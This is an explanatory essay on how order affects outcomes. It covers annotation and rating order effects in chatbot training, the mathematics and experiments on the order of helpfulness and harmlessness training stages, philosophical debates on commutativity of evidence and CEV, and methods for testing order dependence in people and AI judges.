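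This is weaker evidence about models than about labels. Different people labelled each version, with only three labels per tweet, so two models would probably have disagreed somewhat even if both groups had answered in the same order. The models also did no better on test labels collected the same way as their training labels, though one would expect them to if each had learned the quirks of its own version.

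Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, used the same labels to study how a tweet's position in a batch of 50 affected its label. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. They may have become tired, bored or used to the language. The data don't show which of these happened, because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order.

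### Rating chatbot answers

Chatbot raters usually compare two answers, and the order in which they see them may affect their ratings. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested this with 94 people and 100 pairs of answers, which some people read as text and others heard as synthetic speech. The answer presented second scored about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between text and speech. The paper cites earlier research in which raters favoured the first answer, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task.

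An advantage of 2.6 points would matter mostly in close calls. It would rarely reverse a clear preference, because when raters picked a winner, their scores for the two answers differed by an average of 42 points in text and 28 in speech. Broukhim and colleagues also found no drift in scores over 20 comparisons, whereas Beck and colleagues did find drift in their study of tweets. However, the sessions in the Broukhim study had fewer items, and its raters were not looking for insults.

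Raters sometimes suspect that earlier items influence their scores. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked annotators to score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 texts, mostly ones that had caused strong disagreement. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42. One annotator suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. This would be another contrast effect, but Gailit and colleagues did not measure it, and the scores could have changed over four months for other reasons.

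Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a slower influence, which they call a *rater state shift*. Someone who spends the morning removing violent posts may judge a chatbot's sympathetic answers differently in the afternoon. They suggest writing an answer's score as *r*(*x*, *y* | *s*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *s* the rater's state. The reward model then learns from an average over the states that raters happened to be in. Collecting more ratings will bring this average closer to a stable preference if raters' states vary around it, but not if most raters are strained in the same way. In that case, the extra ratings will give a more precise estimate of what strained people prefer.

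This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect, and they note that public datasets rarely record what raters had seen earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) provides some related evidence from an experiment on drawing out annotators' lived experience. The 60 people in the elicitation group gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among 44 controls. The elicitation group's ratings were higher both among people with relevant experience and among those without it, so averaging across people with and without that experience would not have removed the difference. The experiment didn't vary the order of items, but it shows that the conditions of rating can shift a whole group's ratings in one direction.

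### Why a small bias can grow

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, but 53% of raters prefer B because they always see it second. The reward model can match this by scoring B higher than A by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The model that maximizes the standard RLHF objective then multiplies the starting model's odds of giving B instead of A by exp(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give B 77% of the time.

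These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the ideal. The bias must also favour a recognizable kind of answer to affect what the model learns. If a developer always showed the new model's answers second, the reward model could learn to favour the new model's style. But if each kind of answer came second half the time, the advantage would largely cancel out across the dataset.

### Two training steps

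Even if every rating were perfect, developers could get different models by using the same data in a different order. Suppose they train a model on two objectives. The model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, form a list θ. The *loss* *L*₁(θ) measures how badly the model does on objective 1. The *gradient* *g*₁ lists the slope of that loss with respect to each parameter, and the *Hessian* *H*₁, the matrix of second derivatives, shows how each slope changes as each parameter changes. *L*₂, *g*₂ and *H*₂ are defined the same way for objective 2.

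One training step on objective 1 changes θ to θ − η*g*₁, where η is the *step size*, a small positive number. This also changes the slope that the model will meet when it starts on objective 2, from *g*₂ to approximately *g*₂ − η*H*₂*g*₁. The second step multiplies that slope by η and subtracts it, so after both steps the parameters are

θ₁₂ ≈ θ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + η²*H*₂*g*₁.

Taking objective 2 first gives

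θ₂₁ ≈ θ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + η²*H*₁*g*₂.

The first two terms are the same in both orders, so the difference is

θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ ≈ η²(*H*₂*g*₁ − *H*₁*g*₂),

with every gradient and Hessian measured at the starting point. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this formula shrinks at least as fast as η³. Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a *Lie bracket*.

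In a one-parameter example, θ is how often a model answers borderline questions, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Objective 1, helpfulness, has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Objective 2, harmlessness, has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at 0. Both second derivatives equal 1. The model starts at θ = 0.5, where the gradients are *g*₁ = −0.5 and *g*₂ = 0.5, and the step size is 0.1.

If helpfulness comes first, θ rises to 0.55, and the harmlessness step then lowers it by a tenth, to 0.495. If harmlessness comes first, θ falls to 0.45, and the helpfulness step then closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.505. The first result minus the second is −0.01, which matches the formula, 0.1² × (−0.5 − 0.5). The results differ because each objective changes θ more when θ is farther from that objective's target, and the first step moves θ away from the other objective's target.

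A gap of 0.01 hardly matters, but developers take far more than one step.

| Training | Helpfulness first | Harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|
| One step on each | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 20 steps on one, then 20 on the other | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Single steps in turn, continued indefinitely | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When a model trains for 20 steps on one objective and then 20 on the other, the second round almost erases the effect of the first. If the steps alternate, the model settles near the middle and its starting point stops mattering, but the last step still has a small effect. A smaller step size would shrink this effect towards zero.

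The order of training data may affect what a neural network learns. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that when a loss is *convex* (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), the order of the data doesn't affect the final solution. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so an early difference in order can lead the network into a different one, and training on the same mixture of data won't necessarily bring the network back.

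### Does the formula work for real models?

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested the formula on small image-classification networks. For small single steps, the measured difference was 99% to 100% of the predicted one. Kwapong also trained networks fully on one task and then on another. When each task had its own outputs, accuracy on the first task fell by an average of about one percentage point in the networks that had learned it well. When the tasks shared outputs, it fell by 19 to 35 points, an effect engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Helpfulness and harmlessness also share outputs, since a chatbot has to satisfy both with the same answer, but language models are much larger and may have more room to keep the two apart.

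Sweeney tested the formula on language models. He trained a model on datasets A and B in both orders and checked which order gave a lower loss on a third dataset, which a random guess would get right half the time. He predicted this from the starting point by combining the Lie bracket with the gradient for the third dataset.

| Training method | Correct after 1 step per dataset | Correct after 20 steps per dataset |
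|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.1% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 98.9% | 72.2% |

The decline means that predictions from the starting point became less reliable after 20 steps, not that order mattered less. The formula also did much worse with AdamW, a widely used training method, and was right in 57% of 1,020 trials with 20 steps per dataset. AdamW keeps a running record of past gradients, which the formula can't account for because it was derived for a method that keeps no such record.

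To order many datasets, Sweeney compares them in pairs to decide which of each pair should come first. The results could form a cycle, as majority votes can, with A before B, B before C, and C before A. Only 1.5% of the sets he examined had such a cycle, mostly where order made little difference. He also suggests using the formula to find an order that protects a chosen ability. A developer who did this would be an agenda setter for the model's training, and would have more power when the objectives conflict more.

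### When order should make no difference

However, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order of the datasets doesn't affect the final model if developers train on one dataset at a time with DPO or a similar method, use the latest model as the reference for each stage, and optimize every stage exactly.

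This works because each dataset then specifies a change, whereas each objective in the one-parameter example specified a target value. If a parameter is set to 0 and to 1, the result depends on which comes last, but adding 2 and subtracting 1 gives the same total in either order. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a cautious answer or a full one. The harmlessness data triple the odds of the cautious answer, and the helpfulness data halve them. The final odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the cautious answer, whichever dataset comes first.

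The theorem requires each dataset to determine these changes uniquely and each stage to reach its optimum. With DPO, an optimum may not exist. If raters always prefer the cautious answer, the loss keeps falling as the odds of that answer grow towards infinity, so the result depends on when training stops. Real training also stops early to limit cost. Tamine and colleagues therefore leave it to experiments to test how accurate their result is in practice.

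### Helpful first or harmless first

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran DPO as the theorem describes, updating the reference model at each stage, but with ordinary, inexact training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training a small set of added parameters. One experiment used separate preference data for harmlessness and helpfulness.

The score is the share of test comparisons in which the trained model prefers the better answer over the worse one more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change.

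| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 67.0% | 38.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 41.1% | 66.1% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 59.7% | 55.4% |

Training on either objective alone made the model worse at the other, so the objectives conflict in these data. But swapping the stages changed the final scores by only about two points. This is much closer to Tamine and colleagues' prediction than to the one-parameter example, where the last objective nearly erased the first. Starting with harmlessness gave slightly better results on both objectives, although gaps this small could partly reflect chance in training.

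The second stage of training undid some of the first. Harmlessness fell by 5.6 points when helpfulness followed it, and helpfulness fell by 10.7 points when harmlessness followed. In Kwapong's image networks, forgetting was nearly the same size as the difference between the two orders, because the last task was learned about as well as if it had been the only one. Here, helpfulness reached only 57.8% when it came last, compared with 66.1% on its own. Each stage reduced what the model gained from the other, so forgetting was considerable but the difference between the orders was small.

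Results varied with the objectives. In another pair of datasets, one rewarded longer answers and the other more coherent ones. Each objective scored higher when it was trained last, length by 3.8 points and coherence by 2.8. With a different safety dataset, which gave a much stronger signal, harmlessness was 95.6% after the first stage and 95.9% after helpfulness training, so the later training did not reduce it.

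Bhandari and colleagues also found that the objectives pushed the parameters in directions nearly at right angles, so the second stage was not simply undoing the first. Order can still matter in that case, because *H*₂*g*₁ and *H*₁*g*₂ can differ even when *g*₁ and *g*₂ are at right angles. Sweeney's results also suggest that directions alone miss some of what determines the better order. For one small Llama model, comparing gradients predicted the better order in 78% of trials, while the Lie bracket predicted it in 92%.

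*OrthAlign* (2025) tests a method designed to prevent such interference by confining the updates for different objectives to separate directions. The paper's harmless rate is the share of the model's answers that are harmless, and its helpful win rate is how often those answers beat a comparison model's.

| Order | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
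| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

*OrthAlign* describes the method as highly robust to order because the average scores are similar. But there is a trade-off within those averages, since each objective scored higher when it came last, by 4.6 points for harmlessness and 9.3 for helpfulness. Someone who asked the second model a difficult medical question would be more likely to notice the 9.3-point difference in helpfulness than the similar average.

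### Does further training remove the difference?

Further training can reverse much of the damage from an earlier stage. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, and helpfulness training then raised it to 57.8%, still 8.3 points below the score after training on the same data without the harmlessness stage. Longer helpfulness training might have closed the gap, but it would probably have reduced harmlessness further. A fairer way to remove the influence of order would be to continue training both final models on the same mixture of data. This would make them converge in the one-parameter example, but it might not in a neural network.

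Models usually go through fine-tuning and then preference training, and evidence from this sequence suggests that early influences can last. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during training, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. On immigration, a small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 percentage points more neutral, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on a set of artificial instructions became 15 points more supportive.

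Preference training afterwards usually changed much less. When Bhatia and colleagues trained on one popular dataset, most shifts on three topics were 13 points or smaller, whichever of three training methods they used. Exceptions included a 27-point increase in support for action on climate change.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much the same as the finished products on a range of safety tests. The result surprised the researchers, who caution that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

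Neither team reversed the stages, so their results don't show that whichever stage comes first determines a model's values. Fine-tuning may have had more influence because of what its data contained. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference data usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style, so preference training gave the model little signal that would change the views it expressed.

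The test used pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the data favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the small Llama model's supportive answers by 53 points. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. So the earlier stage still mattered, but later training could shift the model's values considerably when the data clearly contrasted opposing positions.

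The training method also mattered. PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, changed the model's support for immigration by at most two points when given the same contrasting data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and found that weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. The penalty works like a softer version of List's priority to the past, because later preferences still count, but only as far as the gain from following them outweighs the penalty for departing from earlier ones.

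## Is dependence on order a fault?

If a developer swaps two training stages and gets a different chatbot, whether that is a fault depends mainly on why the order made a difference and whom the result affects. The same is true if a court reaches a different decision after rearranging its questions, or a person reaches a different view after rearranging her reading.

### Results that turn on an accident

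Suppose the man with the suit decides that distance matters morally and buys the suit. If a distant child's parents asked him to justify this, he could defend his view about distance, and they could argue with him. But he holds that view only because he considered the similarity between the two cases last. If he had considered it first, he might have sent the money. The parents have no reason to accept a result that depends on the order in which he considered things, and arguably he doesn't either.

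Philosophers who study belief often treat dependence on order as a fault. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner sets out the principle that the order in which someone gets evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for her to believe. Gardiner uses it to criticize a common version of the view that people should move towards the opinions of equally qualified people who disagree with them. Suppose a curator is 40% confident that a painting is genuine, and moves halfway towards the opinion of each colleague she meets. If she meets a colleague who is 80% confident and then one who is certain that it is a fake, she moves to 60% and then to 30%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she moves to 20% and then to 50%. She has heard the same two opinions either way, so it is hard to see why their order should affect how doubtful she ends up.

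An accidental origin doesn't discredit every value, though. People who love their home town would probably have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and learning this gives them no reason to stop. But someone can love her town without thinking that everyone else should. The man thinks his conclusion about distant children holds for anyone in his position, so its accidental origin is more troubling. The stakes matter too. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, observes that tossing a coin is a sensible way to choose between two cereals but seems far too casual a way to choose between two lives.

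A separate complaint is that whoever sets the order can often choose the result, as an agenda setter can in a vote, even though nobody gave her that authority. Members of a committee may have elected her to run the meeting without realizing that they were also letting her decide the outcome. Drawing the order by lot would remove this power, but the result would be just as arbitrary.

In his proposal for CEV, Yudkowsky jokes that certain random seeds, the numbers that start off a program's random choices, might make a particular person ruler of Australia. He offers to pick the seeds by rolling thirteen dice, then auction the dice on eBay. He sees little point in fighting over the seeds, which makes sense if nobody can predict what each one would do. But an agenda setter who knows how people will vote can predict the result of each voting order, and so has a reason to fight over which one is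 used.

### Evidence in a different order

Sometimes order matters for a good reason. Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* gives the example of a traffic light. A driver who sees red and then green should expect a clear junction, but one who sees green and then red should not. The order matters because it is a fact about the light. If the driver wrote down the time of each observation, a friend could read the notes in any order and reach the same conclusion. The man, by contrast, learns nothing about suits or ponds from the order in which he thinks about them.

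There is a harder case, in which a respected rule for revising beliefs seems to give different answers in different orders. Bayes's rule assumes that people become certain of what they learn, but a glance at a jellybean in dim light might only make someone 80% sure that it is red. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. Suppose an experience changes a person's probability for a claim E from *p*(E) to *q*(E). Under *Jeffrey conditionalization*, her new probability for any other claim A is

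*q*(A) = *q*(E) × *p*(A | E) + *q*(not E) × *p*(A | not E).

In Weisberg's example, someone starts out 10% sure that the jellybean is red. One glance raises this to 80%, and another raises it to 90%. If the two new values come in the opposite order, she ends at 80%. Critics saw it as a serious defect in the rule that the last value always replaces the earlier one.

*Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange 2000) defends the rule. As Weisberg explains the defence, reversing the order of the numbers doesn't reverse the order of the experiences. This is easier to see from each glance's *Bayes factor*, the number by which it multiplies the odds that the bean is red.

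| Sequence | Factor for first glance | Factor for second glance | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 90% | 36 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 10%, 90%, 80% (numbers swapped) | 81 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 10%, 20%, 90% (glances swapped) | 2.25 | 36 | 90% |

In the middle row, the second glance counts as evidence against red, so it can't be either of the original glances. When the original glances swap places, as in the bottom row, she ends at 90% again.

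This result also holds when the two experiences bear on different questions. Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that two updates give the same result in either order if each update has the same Bayes factors in both orders. When enough combinations of answers are possible, the two orders give the same result only if the factors match. Wagner credits the basic insight to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a person's new probability reflects all her evidence, not just the most recent.

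Hartry Field, who first worked out this approach in 1978, took the factor to measure the sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected that repeating the same stimulus would then make someone almost certain. At 2.25 per glance, ten identical glances would raise her confidence from 10% to 99.7%, although she would learn nothing new from the later ones. Wagner thinks the mathematics still works if the factor measures what she learns instead. Likewise, when reconciling values, hearing one argument ten times shouldn't count as hearing ten arguments.

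Weisberg raises a different problem, which is that what someone should learn from an experience depends on what else she believes. Suppose a glance raises her confidence about the bean's colour from 10% to 90%, which multiplies her odds by 81. If she then notices that the lamps are tinted red, she should go back to 10%. If she notices the lamps first, the glance should leave her at 10%. She should therefore end at 10% in either order, but Jeffrey's rule makes this impossible. For the order not to matter, the glance must multiply her odds by 81 in both cases, so it would take her to 90% even if she already knew about the lamps. Noticing the lamps afterwards can't bring her back down either, because their colour had no bearing on the bean's colour before she looked, and the rule keeps the two unrelated after she looks.

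Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Wagner replies in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* (2011) that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg’s Paradox is a False Alarm* (2014), Huber also denies that there is a problem. Gallow finds Weisberg's argument compelling and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background beliefs.

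Lange's defence shows that the two sequences contained different evidence, not that order alone may decide what someone believes. Someone could defend an order effect on values in the same way. For example, the woman who read a novel about refugees and an essay on loyalty may have learned something different from the novel when she read it second. But Bayes factors separate what a person has learned from what she believed before, and values have no agreed equivalent. We can judge what the novel taught her only by how much it changed her values, so this defence could excuse any order effect.

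### Decisions that others rely on

Courts that follow precedent deliberately give priority to earlier rulings. Suppose a court must decide whether shops have to honour misprinted prices. If the first case involves a pensioner who crossed town for a cheap heater, the judges may side with customers. If it involves a dealer who ordered 500 televisions at a tenth of their value, they may side with shops. Later courts follow that ruling, so which case happened to come first could settle the law for decades.

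Over those decades, however, shops will have changed how they check their advertisements, and customers will have learned what to expect. A judge who would have preferred the other rule now has a reason that the first court didn't have for keeping this one. Following precedent also means that two customers with the same complaint get the same answer, even from different judges.

These reasons support keeping a decision, but they don't show that it was right or justify the order in which the cases arrived. They can also be weak. Slave owners relied on the laws that protected slavery, but their reliance was not a good reason to keep those laws. A court that can overrule its worst decisions gets much of the benefit of precedent while limiting the damage from an unlucky first case.

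A person can have similar reasons to stand by an earlier conclusion, for instance if she has made promises because of it or built a career on it. The man who privately makes up his mind about suits on Monday has no such reason on Tuesday. These reasons also wouldn't apply to a process like CEV if it only predicted how people would reflect, because nobody makes plans that depend on the third step of a prediction. A designer who let early steps bind later ones would need some other justification.

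### When any of several endpoints will do

Others share Yudkowsky's willingness to accept any of several good endpoints. In an online discussion, a defender of CEV imagined a thousand copies of a trusted researcher living together in comfort, with no time limit, until a large majority agreed on a plan for an AI to carry out. Slightly different versions of this arrangement might lead to different plans. The defender would be fairly happy with a random choice among them, but added that this doesn't make every possible plan acceptable.

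Choosing an endpoint at random is sensible if all the endpoints are much better than the present. Suppose a woman rates the world as it is at 0 and two possible endpoints at 90 and 95. She loses at most 5 points by choosing at random, but at least 90 by refusing to choose. If she instead rates the endpoints at 95 and −200, a random choice is worth −52.5 on average, so she would do better to leave the world as it is.

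Her ratings come from her present values, which may be no better a guide than the ancient Greeks' values would be for modern civilization. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at CEV's predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future.

Judging an endpoint by the values someone would have on reaching it is no safer. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now instead of in three months, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she would not have wanted any other. Her later gladness would be sincere, but it is a poor reason to conceive now. Another character, Cheragh, is deciding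 whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so she can't choose by trying to avoid regret. Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's different selves instead of letting one of them decide.

Dependence on order is hardest to defend when people who reached different endpoints would condemn each other. Horne describes a woman, Greenie, who wants a happy, stimulating life and cares deeply about the environment. With full information and coherent desires, one version of her might become a conservationist and another an eco-terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations. The terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would be horrified by the violence. If Greenie chose between them at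 random, she would get a life that an equally well-informed version of herself considered a disaster.

Yudkowsky also suggested a more cautious kind of tolerance. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Later in the same text, he became wary of building in such rules from the start, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt.

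Endpoints that seem similar to the person reflecting may differ greatly for someone else. The man might be almost equally content to send his money abroad or to spend it at the tailor's, but his choice could decide whether a child lives. A person can reasonably be relaxed about which of several good lives she ends up living, but she needs a better argument to be relaxed about what she owes other people.

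### Choosing an endpoint

If reflection could lead a person to several different sets of values, perhaps she has to choose among them. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls someone's values *under-defined* if even all the facts about her wouldn't settle which set of values is hers. The essay compares morality with athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways, and neither way is the correct one. A runner can know this and still devote herself to marathons. Similarly, someone can commit to one reasonable idea of doing good while accepting that an equally thoughtful person might choose another.

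On this view, waiting for reflection to settle everything can be a mistake. A person who reflects already uses her judgment to decide what to read, whom to talk to and when to stop. If she trusts her judgment that far, she may be entitled to form some moral convictions now. The essay quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now", since a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she lets them.

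The essay doesn't recommend a closed mind, and notes that intelligent, decent-seeming people have often failed to recognize the moral catastrophes of their time. It treats under-defined values as a problem only if someone would reflect differently once she understood her assumptions. For example, she might be putting off every commitment because she wrongly expects reflection to reveal a single correct answer.

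This gives people a reason to find out about order effects. If a woman knows that a different reading order would have given her different values, and still stands by the ones she has, they are more her own than if she had never considered the alternatives. But the order has already shaped the values she uses to make that decision, so her decision can't show that the order did no harm. Yudkowsky doubted that a single moral theory was waiting for humanity to find it, and expected people to reach an answer "the hard way, by making the decision". A group would first need to agree on how to decide, and someone would have to set the agenda for that discussion too.

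Horne considers two ways for a person to deal with having many ideal selves. In the *democratic solution*, the selves vote on what she should do. One possible method is a Borda count, in which each self ranks *n* options and gives *n* − 1 points to its favourite, *n* − 2 to the next, and so on. Because the selves rank all the options together, no option gains from being considered last. Extreme options such as eco-terrorism would probably lose, since few of the other selves would support them. Options could still tie. If three selves had the same rankings as the three-voter committee, each option would get three points. Horne thinks voting theorists could solve such problems, and objects mainly that no real person could work out the result of the vote. Even if Greenie could, she might not feel moved to obey it, because the selves on the winning side might have voted for incompatible reasons.

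Horne prefers the *trusteeship solution*, in which Greenie, as she is now, would choose one of her ideal selves and give it authority over her life. This leaves the final choice to the least informed version of her, which may seem odd, but Horne replies that every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so the idealization is complete before she chooses. Her choice also affects what is rational later. If she commits herself to climate science and is then tempted by banking, her ideal selves at that point will consider her commitment and what she would lose by breaking it, much as a court considers precedent.

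As Horne acknowledges, trusteeship settles what Greenie should do only if there is a definite answer about which self she would choose. But she would have many selves to consider, and the experiments on moral judgment suggest that those she met first could affect how she saw the rest. She might find the eco-terrorist thrilling after meeting the banker and repellent after meeting the marine biologist. Her choice would then also depend on the order in which she met them.

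Trusteeship also lets Greenie decide matters that affect other people. Horne accepts that she might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is what she has been looking for. She may be entitled to decide what sort of person to become, but the people who work at the power station have not agreed to let her decide what happens to them.

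## How can dependence on order be detected?

A single run of a procedure can't show whether its endpoint depends on order, because the endpoint looks the same whether every order leads there or only one does. Greenie, for example, might choose the eco-terrorist without ever learning that meeting her ideal selves in a different order would have led her to the marine biologist. Someone can detect this dependence by running the procedure again in other orders and comparing the results, or by studying its rules to prove that order can or can't make a difference.

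### Trying other orders

A tester can try all six orders of three conflicts, but ten conflicts have 3,628,800 orders, so she has to take a sample. Suppose she already has one endpoint, and a share *f* of all orders leads to a different one. Each order she picks at random has probability 1 − *f* of leading to the same endpoint, so the probability that *k* random orders all fail to reveal the dependence is (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

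| Share of orders that lead elsewhere | Random runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 59 random orders all lead to the same endpoint, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of orders lead elsewhere, however many conflicts there are.

Finding no dependence in a random sample of orders is reassuring when the order comes about by accident, but not when someone chooses it. If only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten items gives a committee's chair what she wants, 100,000 random runs would miss it 97% of the time. But the chair wouldn't pick at random. She would choose an outcome and search for an order that produces it, so a tester worried about her should do the same.

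Software engineers have a better way to choose which orders to test than picking them at random. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed failure reports and found that when the order of events mattered, the failure generally depended on whether one event came before another, though not necessarily immediately before. Two runs, one in any order and one in its reverse, cover both orders of every pair of events. In *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) extend this to larger groups. For ten events, 14 runs cover every order of any three, and 72 cover every order of any four. They tested a system in which people connect devices to a laptop by hand, and found several faults that a single order and its reverse would have missed.

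The same can happen with values. Suppose three ministers take their questions in the order education, taxes, health, defence. They approve education, reject a tax rise, approve health and have to turn down defence. In the reverse order, they approve defence and health, reject a tax rise and turn down education. These two runs show that order matters, but they don't show that the ministers could end up with a tax rise they all oppose. That happens only if taxes come last. Testing the six orders that Kuhn and colleagues list for four events would reveal this outcome, because each event comes last in at least one of them.

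### How far apart are the endpoints?

Finding two endpoints shows that order matters but not how much. The simplest measure is the number of claims on which the endpoints differ. Any two endpoints the man with the suit can reach differ on two of his three claims. If he accepts a claim in one order and leaves it open in another, the tester could count that as half a difference. For rankings, she can count the pairs of options that the two rankings place in opposite order, and for budgets she can add up the differences in spending.

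Counting claims gives them all equal weight, although a claim about letting a child drown matters more than a claim about whether two cases differ morally. The tester could weight each claim by its importance, but the man may also judge importance differently at each endpoint. She could use the weights he gave the claims at the start, or she could compare what he would do at each endpoint instead of the claims, such as how much money he would send abroad.

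She also has to decide whether to report the average distance or the largest. The average is more useful if the order is accidental. If someone with an interest in the result sets the order, the largest distance is a better guide to the harm that person could do.

### Testing people

Someone who faces the same conflicts twice will remember his earlier answers, so most experiments on order effects give different orders to different people. If people are assigned to orders at random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the order.

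Comparing groups that see the same material in different orders reveals little about the individuals in them. The gap between the groups' answers gives only the minimum share of people who are sensitive to order. If both groups split evenly, there is no gap, yet every person might have answered differently in the other order. Finding no difference between groups is therefore evidence that order doesn't change the overall result, which may be all a pollster needs, but it doesn't show whether a particular person's values depend on what they read first.

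The method also needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who approve of an act, a study needs about 390 people in each group, so comparing 14 orders would take more than 5,000. Giving each person a separate random order requires fewer people. For any two conflicts, about half the people meet one first and half meet the other first, so 780 people are enough to test any single pair. But ten conflicts make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant by chance.

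Researchers could learn more about individuals by asking the same people the same questions months later in a different order. Some people would change their minds anyway, so a second group should answer twice in the same order. If 30% of people changed their answers when the order changed and 20% when it didn't, order probably made some difference, but the researchers couldn't tell which of the 30% it had affected.

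### Testing AI judges

Developers often use language models to grade or compare other models' answers. These AI judges are easier to test than people, because a tester can start a new conversation in which the judge has no record of its earlier verdict. Testers usually show a judge two answers, reverse their order and check whether the same answer wins.

A judge may also change its verdict by chance, and repeating some comparisons without swapping anything shows how often this happens. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) both swapped options and repeated identical requests when they tested AI models on tasks from political science. Swapping the options changed the winner in between 8% and 9% of comparisons, but identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, so chance can explain only a small part of the changes after swapping.

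Some studies don't separate the effect of order from random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict. Yagubyan treats this as a measure of how much a judge varies when nothing changes, but the order of the answers varied at random between repeats. One of the models favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs, so some of the 13.6% is probably due to order.

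The opposite mistake is to repeat comparisons without ever swapping the order, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and measured *position bias* as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement across repeats but also had the largest position bias, at 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.2 points.

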